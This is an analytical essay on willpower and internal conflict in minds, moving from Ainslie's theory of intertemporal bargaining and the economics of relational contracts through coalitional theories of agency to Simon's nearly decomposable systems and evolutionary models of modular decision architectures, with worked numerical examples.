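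This doesn't fully answer Bratman, because an angel who fixes the future makes tonight's choice useless both as a sign and as a cause. A stronger reply within the theory is that tomorrow's self will remember tonight's choice and base its confidence on that memory, so tonight's choice does affect tomorrow's, through belief. To test whether the choice matters as a sign or as a cause, one could ask what a smoker would do if he knew he would completely forget tonight's cigarette. Smoking it would still be a sign of what he was like, but no later self could treat it as a precedent. If Ainslie's account works through memory in this way, the smoker should give in.

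Bratman's own explanation was that people are planning agents. They adopt policies, have good reason not to reconsider them every time they are tempted, and care about whether they will later regret abandoning them. Ainslie objects that such explanations do not identify what stops a strong temptation from making a person reconsider. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) argues that refusing to reconsider works either because the person sees something larger at stake or because they keep the temptation out of mind. The two disagree partly because Bratman wanted to know what it is rational for the pianist to do, while Ainslie wanted to know what could move him to do it.

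### Doubts about the curve

Ainslie acknowledges that when researchers examine adults individually, an exponential curve fits the financial choices of about half of them better than a hyperbola does. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) note that several recent studies found no special preference for immediate money. But in their own study of 697 low-income Chinese high school students, they found a strong preference for both immediate money and immediate food.

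Ainslie replies that animals and children discount hyperbolically, so adults who don't discount this way have probably learned to compensate. Elsewhere he suggests that people manage this mainly when they compete for things that are easy to count, where others could exploit their inconsistency. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because consistent adults count as successful bargainers rather than counterexamples.

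Other researchers attribute impulsive choices to arousal. They argue that hunger, anger or sexual excitement makes a nearby reward more attractive, so no special discount curve is needed to explain the choice. Ainslie accepts that arousal explains some cases, but points out that people also change their minds about rewards that are months away and procrastinate without any excitement.

Bundling doesn't require an exact hyperbola either. Suppose the woman counts everything after today at half its value, with no further discount. She takes 60 now over 100 tomorrow, because the 100 is worth only 50 to her today. If the choice also settles one later occasion, taking the smaller rewards is worth 60 + 30 = 90 and waiting is worth 50 + 50 = 100, so she waits. Ainslie's account of personal rules would therefore still hold if the discount curve had a somewhat different shape, as long as immediate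 rewards have an advantage that distant ones lack.

### Resolve and suppression

For most of his career, Ainslie used "willpower" to mean bargaining of this kind. In 2021 he divided willpower into two kinds, resolve and suppression. *Resolve* puts more at stake in the present choice by treating it as a test case. *Suppression* keeps a person from reweighing the choice, for example by looking away from the cake. Ainslie compares resolve to saving an unpopular measure in a legislature by attaching it to a more popular bill, and suppression to saving it by having the member who has the floor avoid recognising the opposition.

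Ainslie thinks that psychologists have mostly studied suppression because it is easier to produce in a laboratory. Suppression takes continual effort and is unstable, whereas successful resolve can become an effortless habit. In *Resolve is always effortful*, the philosophers Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept the distinction but think that resolve always takes effort. They think Ainslie's effortless cases are habits formed by earlier resolve.

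Ainslie's account of suppression is closer to the planner models than his earlier work was. He likens suppression to a chairman's power to defer a vote, which is a limited form of authority. The chairman still depends on the members, since in Ainslie's view people suppress a temptation only when they expect a net gain in reward from doing so.

### Agreements without a court

Firms also make agreements that no court can enforce. A buyer may promise a bonus for good work when both sides can recognise good work but neither could prove it to a judge. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) studies such *relational contracts*, which hold only if each side gains more from keeping its word than from breaking it. On his website, Picoeconomics, Ainslie himself likens personal rules to self-enforcing contracts in which a person stakes the expectation of future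 self-control against each impulse.

In the model of Baker and colleagues, an employer and a worker can keep such an agreement when

largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (joint gain per period with the agreement − joint gain per period without it) / *r*,

where *r* is the interest rate per period. Suppose the employer owes 30 for good work and nothing for poor work, and the agreement makes the pair better off by 5 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, the future of the agreement is worth 5/0.1 = 50, and the employer pays. At 20% it is worth only 25, so the employer would do better to keep the 30. The smoker's rule has the same structure. Giving in gains her 10 now, and the rule holds if the later restraint that depends on it is worth more.

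Whether an agreement holds depends as much on what people can fall back on as on its terms. Baker and colleagues show that a mediocre market can prevent people from forming a better arrangement inside a firm, because whoever breaks a promise can fall back on the market. By analogy, someone who could live fairly comfortably as a smoker has less to lose by breaking a rule against smoking.

Even when one party is in charge, the other has to trust it to keep its promises. Suppose a product is worth 100 to the buyer and 40 to anyone else, and the buyer has promised to pay 90. If the supplier is independent and the buyer breaks the promise, they will bargain and settle at 70, halfway between 40 and 100, so the buyer saves only 20. An employer already owns the product and can save all 90. Promises of large rewards are therefore more credible between firms than inside them. Ownership works better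 when outside prices vary widely. If the product's value elsewhere rises to 90, an independent supplier can bargain for 95 and is tempted to abandon the agreed price, while an employee can't do this because the employer owns the product.

Something similar may be true of minds, though neither Ainslie nor Baker and colleagues make this claim. A planner that persuades a tired person to work by promising rest tomorrow can later cancel the rest, but such promises will then stop working. Authority would help more where temptations vary widely in strength. With ten choices at stake and complete confidence, the woman's rule holds while the reward for giving in tonight is below about 66. A reward of 70 on an exceptional evening would break the rule, and the lapse could end it for ordinary evenings too. A part of the mind with the power to forbid smoking could still forbid it when the reward was above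 66.

Self-enforcing rules should therefore work best for temptations that come often, vary little and have clear limits. They are least useful for a single choice with large consequences, such as whether to empty a pension fund, because there is no series of similar choices to put at stake.

They also adapt badly. In a 2002 conversation that Gibbons reports, Williamson described relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them", since the parties have to work out much of what a deal means as they go. A dieter likewise finds out only at a wedding whether her rule covers wedding cake. Two firms can discuss such a case and amend their agreement, but the dieter judges her own case while looking at the cake, so she cannot easily tell a sensible amendment from an excuse. She may be safest keeping a rule that no longer makes sense. Williamson's reason for hierarchy applies here, because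 an arbiter could decide the new case without putting the whole agreement in doubt.

However, the arbiter would have to be unaffected by the temptation. If the prospect of cake can sway its ruling, the dieter is no better off than before. A bank that locks up savings meets this condition because the saver's desire to spend does not affect it.

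## The view that capable minds remain coalitions

Ainslie's interests bargain because no planner is strong enough to rule them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks capable minds in general work similarly. His theory of *coalitional agency* treats an agent as a group of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent as a smaller group of the same kind. He expects subagents to keep their own interests even in minds far more capable than human ones. Wentworth and Lorell thought that capable subagents would arrive at a single utility function by making contracts with each other, but Ngo doubts that they would accept one.

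### Two people and some cakes

Ngo imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. They want to merge into one expected-utility maximiser. Under assumptions that seem reasonable, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the merged agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs.

Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, each cake adds 0.6 to the merged agent's utility when Alice eats it and 0.4 when Bob does, so Alice gets all ten. If the weights are both 0.5, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent between five cakes each and ten for Bob, and the smallest bribe could decide the division. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so the merged agent could not value the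 toss for being fair. Whoever lost the toss would also gain nothing by keeping the agreement.

The example depends on Alice and Bob valuing cake in proportion to how much they get. If each extra cake mattered less than the last, equal weights would give them five each. One reader of Ngo's post added that people who valued cake in proportion would not mind a gamble. They could agree to give all the cake to whoever turned out to be easier to supply, and both could then expect more than from an even split. Ngo accepted this but replied that both would be tempted to misreport how hard they were to supply, and that the loser would want to back out.

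The temptation to misreport is the stronger part of his case, because it does not depend on how people value cake. Averaging two utilities requires knowing what they are, and usually the only way to find out is to ask. Suppose Alice and Bob watch whichever film has the higher total rating. Alice's honest ratings are 6 for a western and 4 for a comedy, and Bob's are 3 and 7, so the comedy wins 11 to 9. If Alice instead gives the western 10 and the comedy 0, the western wins 13 to 7. Bob can exaggerate too, and the ratings are then very little guide to what either of them wants.

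### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo concludes that subagents would prefer a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly. Economists call such a procedure incentive-compatible. For example, if one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter has good reason to cut evenly and does not need to trust anyone.

A procedure also covers decisions that nobody has foreseen. Subagents with limited foresight can agree to divide decisions by subject, take turns at random, or vote, even though they cannot agree in advance on what to do in every situation. Williamson's firms cannot write a complete contract for the same reason.

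For beliefs, Ngo proposes a prediction market in which subagents buy and sell claims about what will happen, and better forecasters gain influence. For actions, he proposes an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan. The winner collects the reward the plan earns, so a subagent expecting a reward of 8 would not bid 9. For values, he favours a vote in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes.

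This kind of vote encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each gets 10 from its own favourite option and nothing from the other's. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 5. If a third option is worth 7 to each, they do better by agreeing to vote for it. But a subagent may begin with an extreme demand to win larger concessions.

The market and the auction both need a currency, and Alonso and colleagues found no evidence of one in the brain. Ngo's proposals may therefore suit artificial minds better than brains, because a designer can supply a currency, and some AI architectures built as markets have one. Ngo describes the theory as vague and tentative, and he has not proved that bargaining subagents would choose these procedures.

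### Fairness between the parts

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies idealised agents, gives a different reason for doubting that a group should have one utility function. The usual argument for expected-utility maximisation rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives it from four axioms. *On The Independence Axiom* describes three as relatively uncontroversial, although Thornley and Petersen dispute one of these, completeness. Garrabrant rejects the fourth, independence, which requires someone who prefers B to A to keep that preference when the same chance of C is added to both.

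His example is a married couple choosing a city. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston, and his preference is the stronger. The husband also has an 80% chance of a wonderful job in California. Garrabrant's rule compares options by the geometric average of the partners' expected utilities, which for two people gives the same ranking as multiplying them. These figures are invented:

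| City | Wife | Husband | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston. But they have to decide now where to go if the job falls through. With Atlanta as the fallback, the wife can expect 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and the husband 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, for a product of 18.48. With Boston as the fallback, they can expect 2 and 9, for a product of 18. They choose Atlanta because the husband already has a good chance of getting what he wants. A couple that added their utilities would choose Boston in both cases.

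Once the job has fallen through, a stranger could try to money-pump them by offering to let them switch to Boston for a small fee. They would refuse, because they settled on Atlanta with this possibility in mind. Like Thornley's agent, they avoid the pump by basing their choice on what happened earlier.

One reader objected that the couple would have an ordinary utility function if "Atlanta after a failed job offer" counted as a different outcome from "Atlanta". Any committee can be made consistent in the same way, by expanding what its preferences are about. Another reader suggested that the husband should compensate his wife for agreeing to Boston, which could leave both better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they had no efficient way to compensate each other. That assumption is debatable for a couple but plausible for drives, which have no money. He thinks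 it also makes sense for one person to treat conflicting preferences this way.

### Agents made of agents

A fair procedure may not be an agent. A couple's rule for choosing cities, for example, has no beliefs and may have no goals. Ngo hopes to solve this by treating the prices in a mind's prediction market as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. He also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company gaining power at the expense of its staff. He observes that some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to make his own desires trust the whole. If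 he is right, human minds can work under either arrangement, so the existence of one does not show that the other is unstable.

Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps predict what it does. One reader's toy model shows how a group of agents can fail this test. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If each suspects that the other will exploit a predictable choice, it makes sense for both to toss a coin. The pair then produce all four combinations of heads and tails equally often. No shared goal could make this their single best plan, because some fixed combination would always serve the goal at least as well.

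*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) comes closer to what Kulveit wants. It represents the members and the group by probabilities over outcomes. The group's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of its members', rescaled to add up to one. If there are two possible outcomes, and two equally weighted members give the first one 90% and 50%, the group gives it 75%. A member benefits from joining if its average welfare is at least as high under the group's probabilities as under its own, and the group is unanimous if every member benefits. This condition identifies groups that everyone has reason to join, but it does not show whether the members will still have separate interests years later.

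### Economies as minds

In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options*, Anna Salamon suggests that minds could develop in several stable ways. A "VNM-agent", named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, has a fixed utility function and always maximises it. Salamon thinks people may become more like whichever ideal they admire, so a tendency towards maximising could be partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Salamon's possible example of a different stable mind is an economy. As *Why Subagents?* also argued, what a market does depends on who holds the wealth. Salamon adds that this breaks the independence axiom. Suppose a farmer with £100 spends £30 on flood defences because there is a chance of a flood. If no flood comes, he has only £70 left to influence what the economy produces, so the mere possibility of a flood has changed what it produces in dry weather. Yet even without a fixed goal, economies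 have become more capable of producing what people will pay for.

Salamon calls this only a "maybe-example", because she knows of no theory of how an economy would protect itself from invaders, thieves or people who capture its central bank. She is equally unsure how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its own machinery. Real economies are also doubtful evidence because they rely on courts and governments to enforce property rights. They show that traders can prosper without a shared goal, but not that they can do so without any authority.

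### Conflict in a well-designed brain

These arguments concern whether agents that start out separate would merge. A brain is different, because natural selection builds all its parts for one animal. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, analysed decision-making systems mathematically and found that conflict among the parts, though seemingly wasteful, may be unavoidable. Under natural physiological limits, the best possible system can contain selfish agents in conflict, even if the system has a single purpose and selection acts only on the whole.

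An invented example shows how limits can have this effect. An animal may find up to three places to go. The meadow has 5 units of food and 6 of danger, the bush has 2 and 1, and the burrow has neither. The value of a place is its food minus its danger, so the meadow is worth −1, the bush 1 and the burrow 0. But the animal's brain is too simple to subtract. One part can compare places by food and another by danger, and each can either choose the best place or rule out the worst. The table shows the value of the place where the animal ends up.

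| Places available | Unlimited brain | Food part alone | Safety part alone | Food part rules out, safety part chooses | Safety part rules out, food part chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Meadow and bush | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bush and burrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Meadow and burrow | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| *Total* | *3* | *−2* | *1* | *0* | *2* |

If the four situations are equally common, the best of the simple designs lets the safety part rule out a place and the food part choose from the rest. The two parts conflict, because when all three places are available the food part would choose the meadow and the safety part the burrow. The animal goes to neither, and does better than if either part had chosen alone.

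The animal's choices are also inconsistent. It picks the burrow over the bush when those are the only places, but picks the bush when the meadow is also available. No ranking of the three places fits both choices. A larger brain that could subtract would remove the inconsistency, so limits on computation better explain why a mind might contain conflict now than why the conflict would persist as the mind became more capable.

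Capable minds still face limits, since harder problems take more computation. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that lack of time could favour separate agents. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee before it can tell how strong the predator is. It can save time by having one part plan the fight while another plans the escape, then using whichever plan suits. The post also suggests that several small circuits with separate goals may be easier to evolve or train than one large circuit that balances them all.

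Simulations give some support for separate goals. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports that learning agents with a separate part for each need coped well as their surroundings changed and their needs multiplied. The paper attributes this to more exploration and a more efficient representation of the problem. Both this result and the fight-or-flee example favour having several parts with different goals. They give less guidance on what should settle conflicts between those parts, because something still has to choose between the two plans when the predator comes closer.

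### Are the subagents only machinery?

One critic of Ngo accepts that a mind may contain subagents but thinks they survive only if they help the whole form accurate beliefs and pursue its goals. His example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that each specialise in a job such as floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. They cooperate so closely that people mistake the colony for a single jellyfish. The critic expects selection to turn the subagents of any highly optimised mind into similar machinery. He also points out that a basic chess program plans well without subagents, so not every agent is a coalition.

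Ngo agrees that the division into subagents has to stop somewhere. At the lowest level he would accept simple maximisers, such as a part that gets 1 for picking up a cup within a second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. He also agrees that a coalition and an ordinary maximiser would behave alike if both were perfect planners. The chess program Stockfish can ignore the usual principles of good play because it calculates so many moves ahead. But Ngo thinks that even a mind well beyond human ability would be nowhere near as good at planning in the real world as Stockfish is at chess.

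Until then, he argues, a mind needs parts that understand the world in different terms. A planner may produce a clever scheme that another part cannot follow but recognises as similar to schemes that have failed before. If the mind relies only on the planner's concepts, it loses this warning. Ngo adds that standard theories of maximisers take an agent's concepts as given, so they do not explain how it should learn new ones. The critic later became less confident in those theories but was still not convinced that coalitions were the answer.

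The warning is a good reason to keep parts that think differently, but those parts could advise the planner without having a vote. Ngo's position also requires that a planner in sole charge would ignore or suppress advice it did not understand. That may well happen, as it does in companies, but he has not shown that it must.

### Decay

Ngo also worries that coalitions get worse with age. His earlier post *Coalitional agency* takes up the economist Robin Hanson's idea that organisations rot as their parts become entangled. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson proposes that systems that adapt to one set of conditions tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. He sees this in brains, species and product designs as well as software. An owner can maintain a building for centuries by replacing worn parts, but after years of adaptation, few parts of an old program or firm can be replaced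 separately. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that the open-source software behind the internet has not decayed in this way.

Coalitions seem especially likely to become entangled because many subagents can influence each decision. Ngo suggests drawing clear boundaries around what each subagent decides and reorganising the subagents from time to time, though they may not trust a reorganisation imposed from above. One reader thought that boundaries might make things worse, because subagents that might negotiate if they had a say would instead look for ways around the boundaries.

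### Why not a hierarchy?

Defenders of this view need to explain why the costs of bargaining do not drive the coalition into a hierarchy, as Williamson's theory would suggest. The parts of a mind depend on one another and cannot leave, and circumstances keep changing. Williamson expected firms to replace bargaining with command under these conditions. If ten subagents discuss each decision in pairs, they need 45 conversations, whereas an arbiter needs only ten. Greater capability does not obviously reduce the costs of bargaining, because more capable subagents also have more complicated matters to discuss.

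Ngo's best answer is that subagents bargain over the procedure once and then use it many times. Suppose bargaining takes 3 units of effort per decision, while agreeing on a voting rule takes 50 units and each vote then takes 1. The rule takes less total effort after 25 decisions. This arrangement resembles one of Williamson's hybrids. The difficulty is enforcing it, and Ngo suggests something like the self-enforcing agreements that Ainslie describes. A mind that breaks its earlier selves' promises has reason to expect that later selves will break its own, so keeping promises benefits them all. Ngo admits that later selves would face great pressure to break a promise that an ignorant earlier self had made.

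A coalition could survive because a hierarchy has worse drawbacks. An arbiter can break its promises, so a subagent has reason to hide information from it or resist it. The arbiter then decides with less knowledge than a vote would have drawn on. This would favour coalitions for large, slow decisions in which a subagent could lose a great deal, and an arbiter for urgent ones.

A coalition could also survive when a hierarchy would work better. Ngo thinks even unintelligent subagents may keep influence they secured early, just as his childhood goals still affect what he does. If such a subagent can veto the creation of an arbiter, the others have to offer it enough in return for agreeing, and without money they may be unable to. The critic suggests that subagents might choose a leader at random, but that would then fail too, because a subagent with a secure position would have to risk losing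 it. But the coalition would still be the worse form of organisation, and a mind that kept it could lose out to minds without such vetoes.

Clear boundaries reduce bargaining costs more directly. If only three of the ten subagents have a say in a decision, it takes three pairwise conversations instead of 45. But narrower boundaries also leave the subagents less to bargain about.

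## The view that minds are loosely joined modules

If the parts of a mind seldom have anything to bargain about, the mind may need neither a coalition nor an arbiter for most of what it does. The case for this view begins with Herbert Simon, who also described employment as obedience within limits. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many kinds of complex systems consist of parts that are strongly linked internally but weakly linked to each other, a property he called near-decomposability.

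Simon called such systems "hierarchies", by which he meant parts within parts, such as cells within tissues within organs, rather than command. He used "formal hierarchy" for organisations with a boss. Here, "nested" describes Simon's systems, and "hierarchy" still means command.

### Two watchmakers

Simon used a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why nested systems are common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to finish 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on.

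Simon compared how long two watchmakers would take to finish a watch, assuming a 1% chance of interruption each time either added a part. He estimated the difference by multiplying three ratios.

| | Tempus | Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblies to finish per watch | 1 | 111 | 1/111 |
| Parts lost per interruption, roughly | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly once started | 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million | 0.99¹⁰, or about 9 in 10 | Tempus needs 20,000 times as many attempts |

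The product is 20 × 20,000 / 111, or about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. This is about twice the true figure, because Simon counted only five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and take ten. By an exact calculation, Tempus needs an average of about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora needs 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long.

Hora's advantage depends on how likely interruptions are. If the chance of an interruption falls to one in a thousand, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps to join his subassemblies.

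Simon thought that evolution faces a similar problem. Even without a designer, a complex organism can arise much sooner if some of the simpler forms that precede it are stable. He concluded that nested systems are common because other complex systems have not had time to evolve, though he did not take the figure of 4,000 literally.

The parable explains how a complex thing gets built, but not how it runs. The wheels of Hora's finished watch all turn together, and one broken wheel can stop the whole watch. A mind too could have evolved part by part and still need constant coordination. Showing that it doesn't need this requires an argument about how nested systems behave once they exist.

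### Fast inside, slow between

Ando and Simon (1961) supplied this argument in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. In this invented example, each row gives a cubicle's temperature in an hour as a weighted average of the present temperatures.

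| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for each room. If the cubicles start at 28, 20, 12 and 4 degrees, their temperatures change as follows.

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
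| 3 | 23.1 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| 24 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 72 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 15.6 |

The temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room shrinks by 78% an hour, but the difference between the rooms shrinks by only 4%. After three hours, the cubicles in each room are at almost the same temperature, though the rooms still differ by 14 degrees. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough, because room A's temperature an hour later is 0.98 times its current temperature plus 0.02 times room B's. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) covers tables of this kind in general.

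Simon concluded that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through summaries of their state, such as a room's average temperature.

If a mind is built this way, an arbiter has little to do from moment to moment. The visual system, for example, could work out that a shape is a dog and pass on only that conclusion. An arbiter could deal with conflicts between such parts slowly and would need only summaries from them. But weak links still matter. In the building, they eventually bring every cubicle to 16 degrees. Conflicts between the modules of a mind might likewise be rare and slow to develop, yet still decide how a person's life turns out.

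### Where exchange is cheap

In *Where Do Transactions Come From?*, Baldwin and Clark (2002) connect this kind of structure to transaction costs. They imagine a smithy with five workers that supplies iron pot hooks to a kitchen with five cooks. Each smith passes materials, tools or information to every other smith at some point, and the cooks do the same among themselves. But only the finished pot hook passes from the smithy to the kitchen. The smiths don't need to know how to make stew, and the cooks don't need to know how to work iron, as long as they agree on what a pot hook is.

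The handover of the pot hook is therefore the easiest place for a sale. Baldwin and Clark define a transaction as a transfer that people standardise, count and pay for. That work is easy for a finished hook, but it would be much harder for a half-finished one, or for the help a master smith gives an apprentice by watching and occasionally correcting him. Firms therefore enclose the places where many complicated transfers occur, so that nobody has to price each one.

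A mind has no money, but its parts still have to use one another's signals. Hunger resembles the pot hook. Digestion involves complex chemistry, but the rest of the mind mainly needs a signal of how hungry the animal is. Conflicts between parts that exchange such simple signals should be easy to settle without an arbiter. If command is useful anywhere, it should be inside the parts, where the links are dense. A mind would then have several small arbiters, each with authority over its own part, and perhaps none over the whole.

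Some exchanges are hard to simplify. Baldwin and Clark describe a car company that in 1994 ordered a new heat-resistant plastic for its interiors and gave the supplier eight requirements, each with a test. It then emerged that the company's designers also wanted the plastic to look rich and glossy, and nobody had a test for that. The supplier had to keep sending batches until the designers liked one. One vague requirement thus led to a lot of back-and-forth between two firms that had tried to keep their dealings simple. A person choosing a career may be in a similar position, because it is hard to specify in advance what would satisfy ambition, affection and fear of boredom.

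### Mundane costs and hold-up

Langlois (2005), in *The Secret Life of Mundane Transaction Costs*, argues that mundane costs, such as those of transport, measuring, inspection and waiting, explain the boundaries of firms at least as well as asset specificity does, and probably much better. These costs arise even if everyone is honest.

His main example is American wheat. In the early nineteenth century, farmers shipped it in sacks, and buyers could trace each sack to the farm it came from. Handling the sacks was expensive, and the empty sacks alone cost two to four cents each. After the railways arrived, it was cheaper to store wheat in bulk, but this mixed the grain of many farms, so a farmer's reputation no longer guaranteed the quality of the wheat. The exchange in Chicago solved the problem by defining standard grades and appointing inspectors. Setting up the grades was a fixed cost,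 but it greatly reduced the cost of each sale.

Langlois relies on historical cases like this one, whereas the evidence for asset specificity includes many statistical studies. Some of those studies fit his view too. The car companies that Monteverde and Teece studied may have made the hardest components themselves because designer and maker had to exchange more information about them. Joskow's results for coal are harder for Langlois to explain. Coal is easy to weigh and grade, yet power stations next to a mine signed longer contracts. Dependence on a partner therefore seems to matter even when mundane costs are low.

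If hold-up is the main problem, the case for an arbiter in the mind depends on whether drives can exploit one another. If mundane transaction costs are the main problem, an arbiter could be useful even among perfectly honest drives, but only where their signals are too complicated to summarise.

Langlois also shows that something can coordinate all the parts without being in charge of them. If seven parts all deal directly with one another, there are 21 links. In his example of a modular system, a central part deals with the other six, which deal with each other only in pairs, so there are nine links. The central part may be a firm that manages the others or a set of standards, like the grades of wheat. A mind could similarly have a shared rule, such as meeting the most urgent need first, instead of an arbiter that considers each case.

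### The multidivisional firm

Williamson used Simon's idea to explain how large companies organise themselves. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Williamson credits as a major influence on his work, had described how companies such as DuPont and General Motors reorganised in the 1920s. Many large companies had separate departments for functions such as manufacturing and sales, and each department dealt with every product. As the companies added products, top managers had to settle more and more disagreements between departments. In the new form, each division looked after one group of products and ran its own manufacturing and sales. A general office monitored the divisions, divided capital among them and decided the company's strategy.

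An invented company that makes cars, lorries and buses shows the benefit. For each product, the designers, factory and sales staff need to talk to one another every day, which makes three daily links per product and nine in all. The three design teams also need to talk to one another once a month, as do the three factories and the three sales teams, which makes nine monthly links.

| Organised by | Daily links between departments | Monthly links between departments |
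|---|---|---|
| Function (design, manufacturing, sales) | 9 | 0 |
| Product (cars, lorries, buses) | 0 | 9 |

Reorganising by product keeps all the links but puts the busiest ones inside the divisions. The general office then has time for slower questions, such as whether to build buses at all. Williamson thought this helped with bounded rationality, because nobody had to follow everything, and with opportunism, because the general office could check whether division managers were pursuing their own aims. In a sample of petroleum companies between 1955 and 1977, those with this structure were more profitable while it was still spreading through the industry, although better-run companies may have adopted it first.

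A mind organised in the same way would have an arbiter that decided only how to share resources and what to aim for over the longer term. Habits and reflexes would run on their own. This is a weaker claim than saying that one part settles every conflict, and it gives the arbiter much less work than a planner who manages a doer's every purchase.

The comparison is weakest where the parts share equipment. A firm's car and bus divisions can have separate factories, but hunger and fear have to use the same legs. Simon had to treat consumption as a similar exception in the economy, because most industries deal mainly with a few others but nearly all of them depend on what consumers buy. The body may be a special case of this kind for minds. Drives with few direct links to one another can still conflict whenever they need the same muscles, and something has to select between them quickly. Whether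 brains do this at one central point is an anatomical question.

### Two advisers and a chooser

Simon argued that nested systems evolve faster. In *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (2010), the economists Bisin and Iantchev asked whether a modular mind would also survive better once it existed. They compared two designs with three modules each. In the modular design, two advisers with no direct link to each other each recommend an action. A third module, the chooser, has its own idea of the best action but cannot carry it out, so it picks whichever recommendation is closer to that idea. In the connected design, all three modules influence one another and together produce a single action.

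Both designs start out perfect and then accumulate harmful mutations over the generations. Suppose an animal should leave its burrow at six o'clock, and each mutation shifts one module's estimate of the departure time an hour later.

| Mutations | Connected design | Modular design |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 hour late | On time |
| Two in the same module | 2 hours late | On time |
| Two in different modules | 2 hours late | 1 hour late |

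If one adviser drifts to seven o'clock, the chooser still prefers the other adviser's recommendation of six. If the chooser drifts, both advisers still recommend six, so it has no later option to pick. Two mutations do harm only if they affect different modules, and then they do less harm than in the connected design. Bisin and Iantchev proved that in a stable environment, a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run, even if both designs use the same amount of energy.

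Much of this result comes from having a spare adviser. Either adviser can do the whole job alone, so one can fail without affecting the animal. The model also assumes that every mutation in the connected design changes what the animal does, although a connected network could have spare capacity too. The proof is therefore better evidence for backup systems than for loose links in general. It concerns two opinions about the same question, not two drives with different goals, such as hunger and fear.

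The connected design is more precise, so it can adjust to small changes in the environment that the modular design doesn't detect. But it uses more energy because it sends more signals, and Bisin and Iantchev cite an estimate that signalling accounts for over three quarters of the brain's energy use. They proved that the modular design still does better if its precision is above a certain level, and that the connected design does better if the modular one is very imprecise.

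For example, suppose conditions alternate between two kinds of year and there are no mutations. The connected design's energy needs reduce its offspring by 5% every year, so over two years it achieves 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of its possible growth. The modular design loses no offspring in the first kind of year but behaves wrongly in the second. If this mistake reduces its offspring by 4%, it achieves 96% of its possible growth and outgrows the connected design. If the mistake reduces its offspring by 20%, it achieves only 80% and grows more slowly than the connected design.

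### Why the advisers go on disagreeing

In a stable environment, natural selection does not remove a mutation that the chooser ignores. In one of Bisin and Iantchev's numerical examples, 63% of the animals end up with modules that disagree about the best action, yet almost all the animals do the right thing, so an observer could not detect the conflict from their behaviour alone.

The result is different if the environment changes every generation and the animals cannot detect the change. A module that favors the wrong action now may favor the right one in the next generation. Families whose modules disagree need fewer mutations to reach the action that suits the new conditions, so they recover faster. In this example, 78% of the population has internal conflict, and between 45% and 90% of each generation does not take the best action at the time.

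In Bisin and Iantchev's model, conflict protects the population against unforeseeable change, much as a mixed portfolio protects an investor, but it leaves many individual animals worse off. Livnat and Pippenger, by contrast, found that conflict could be part of the best possible design for a single brain. Bisin and Iantchev's model explains why evolution might leave conflict in minds, but not why a capable mind would keep it if it could reorganise itself.

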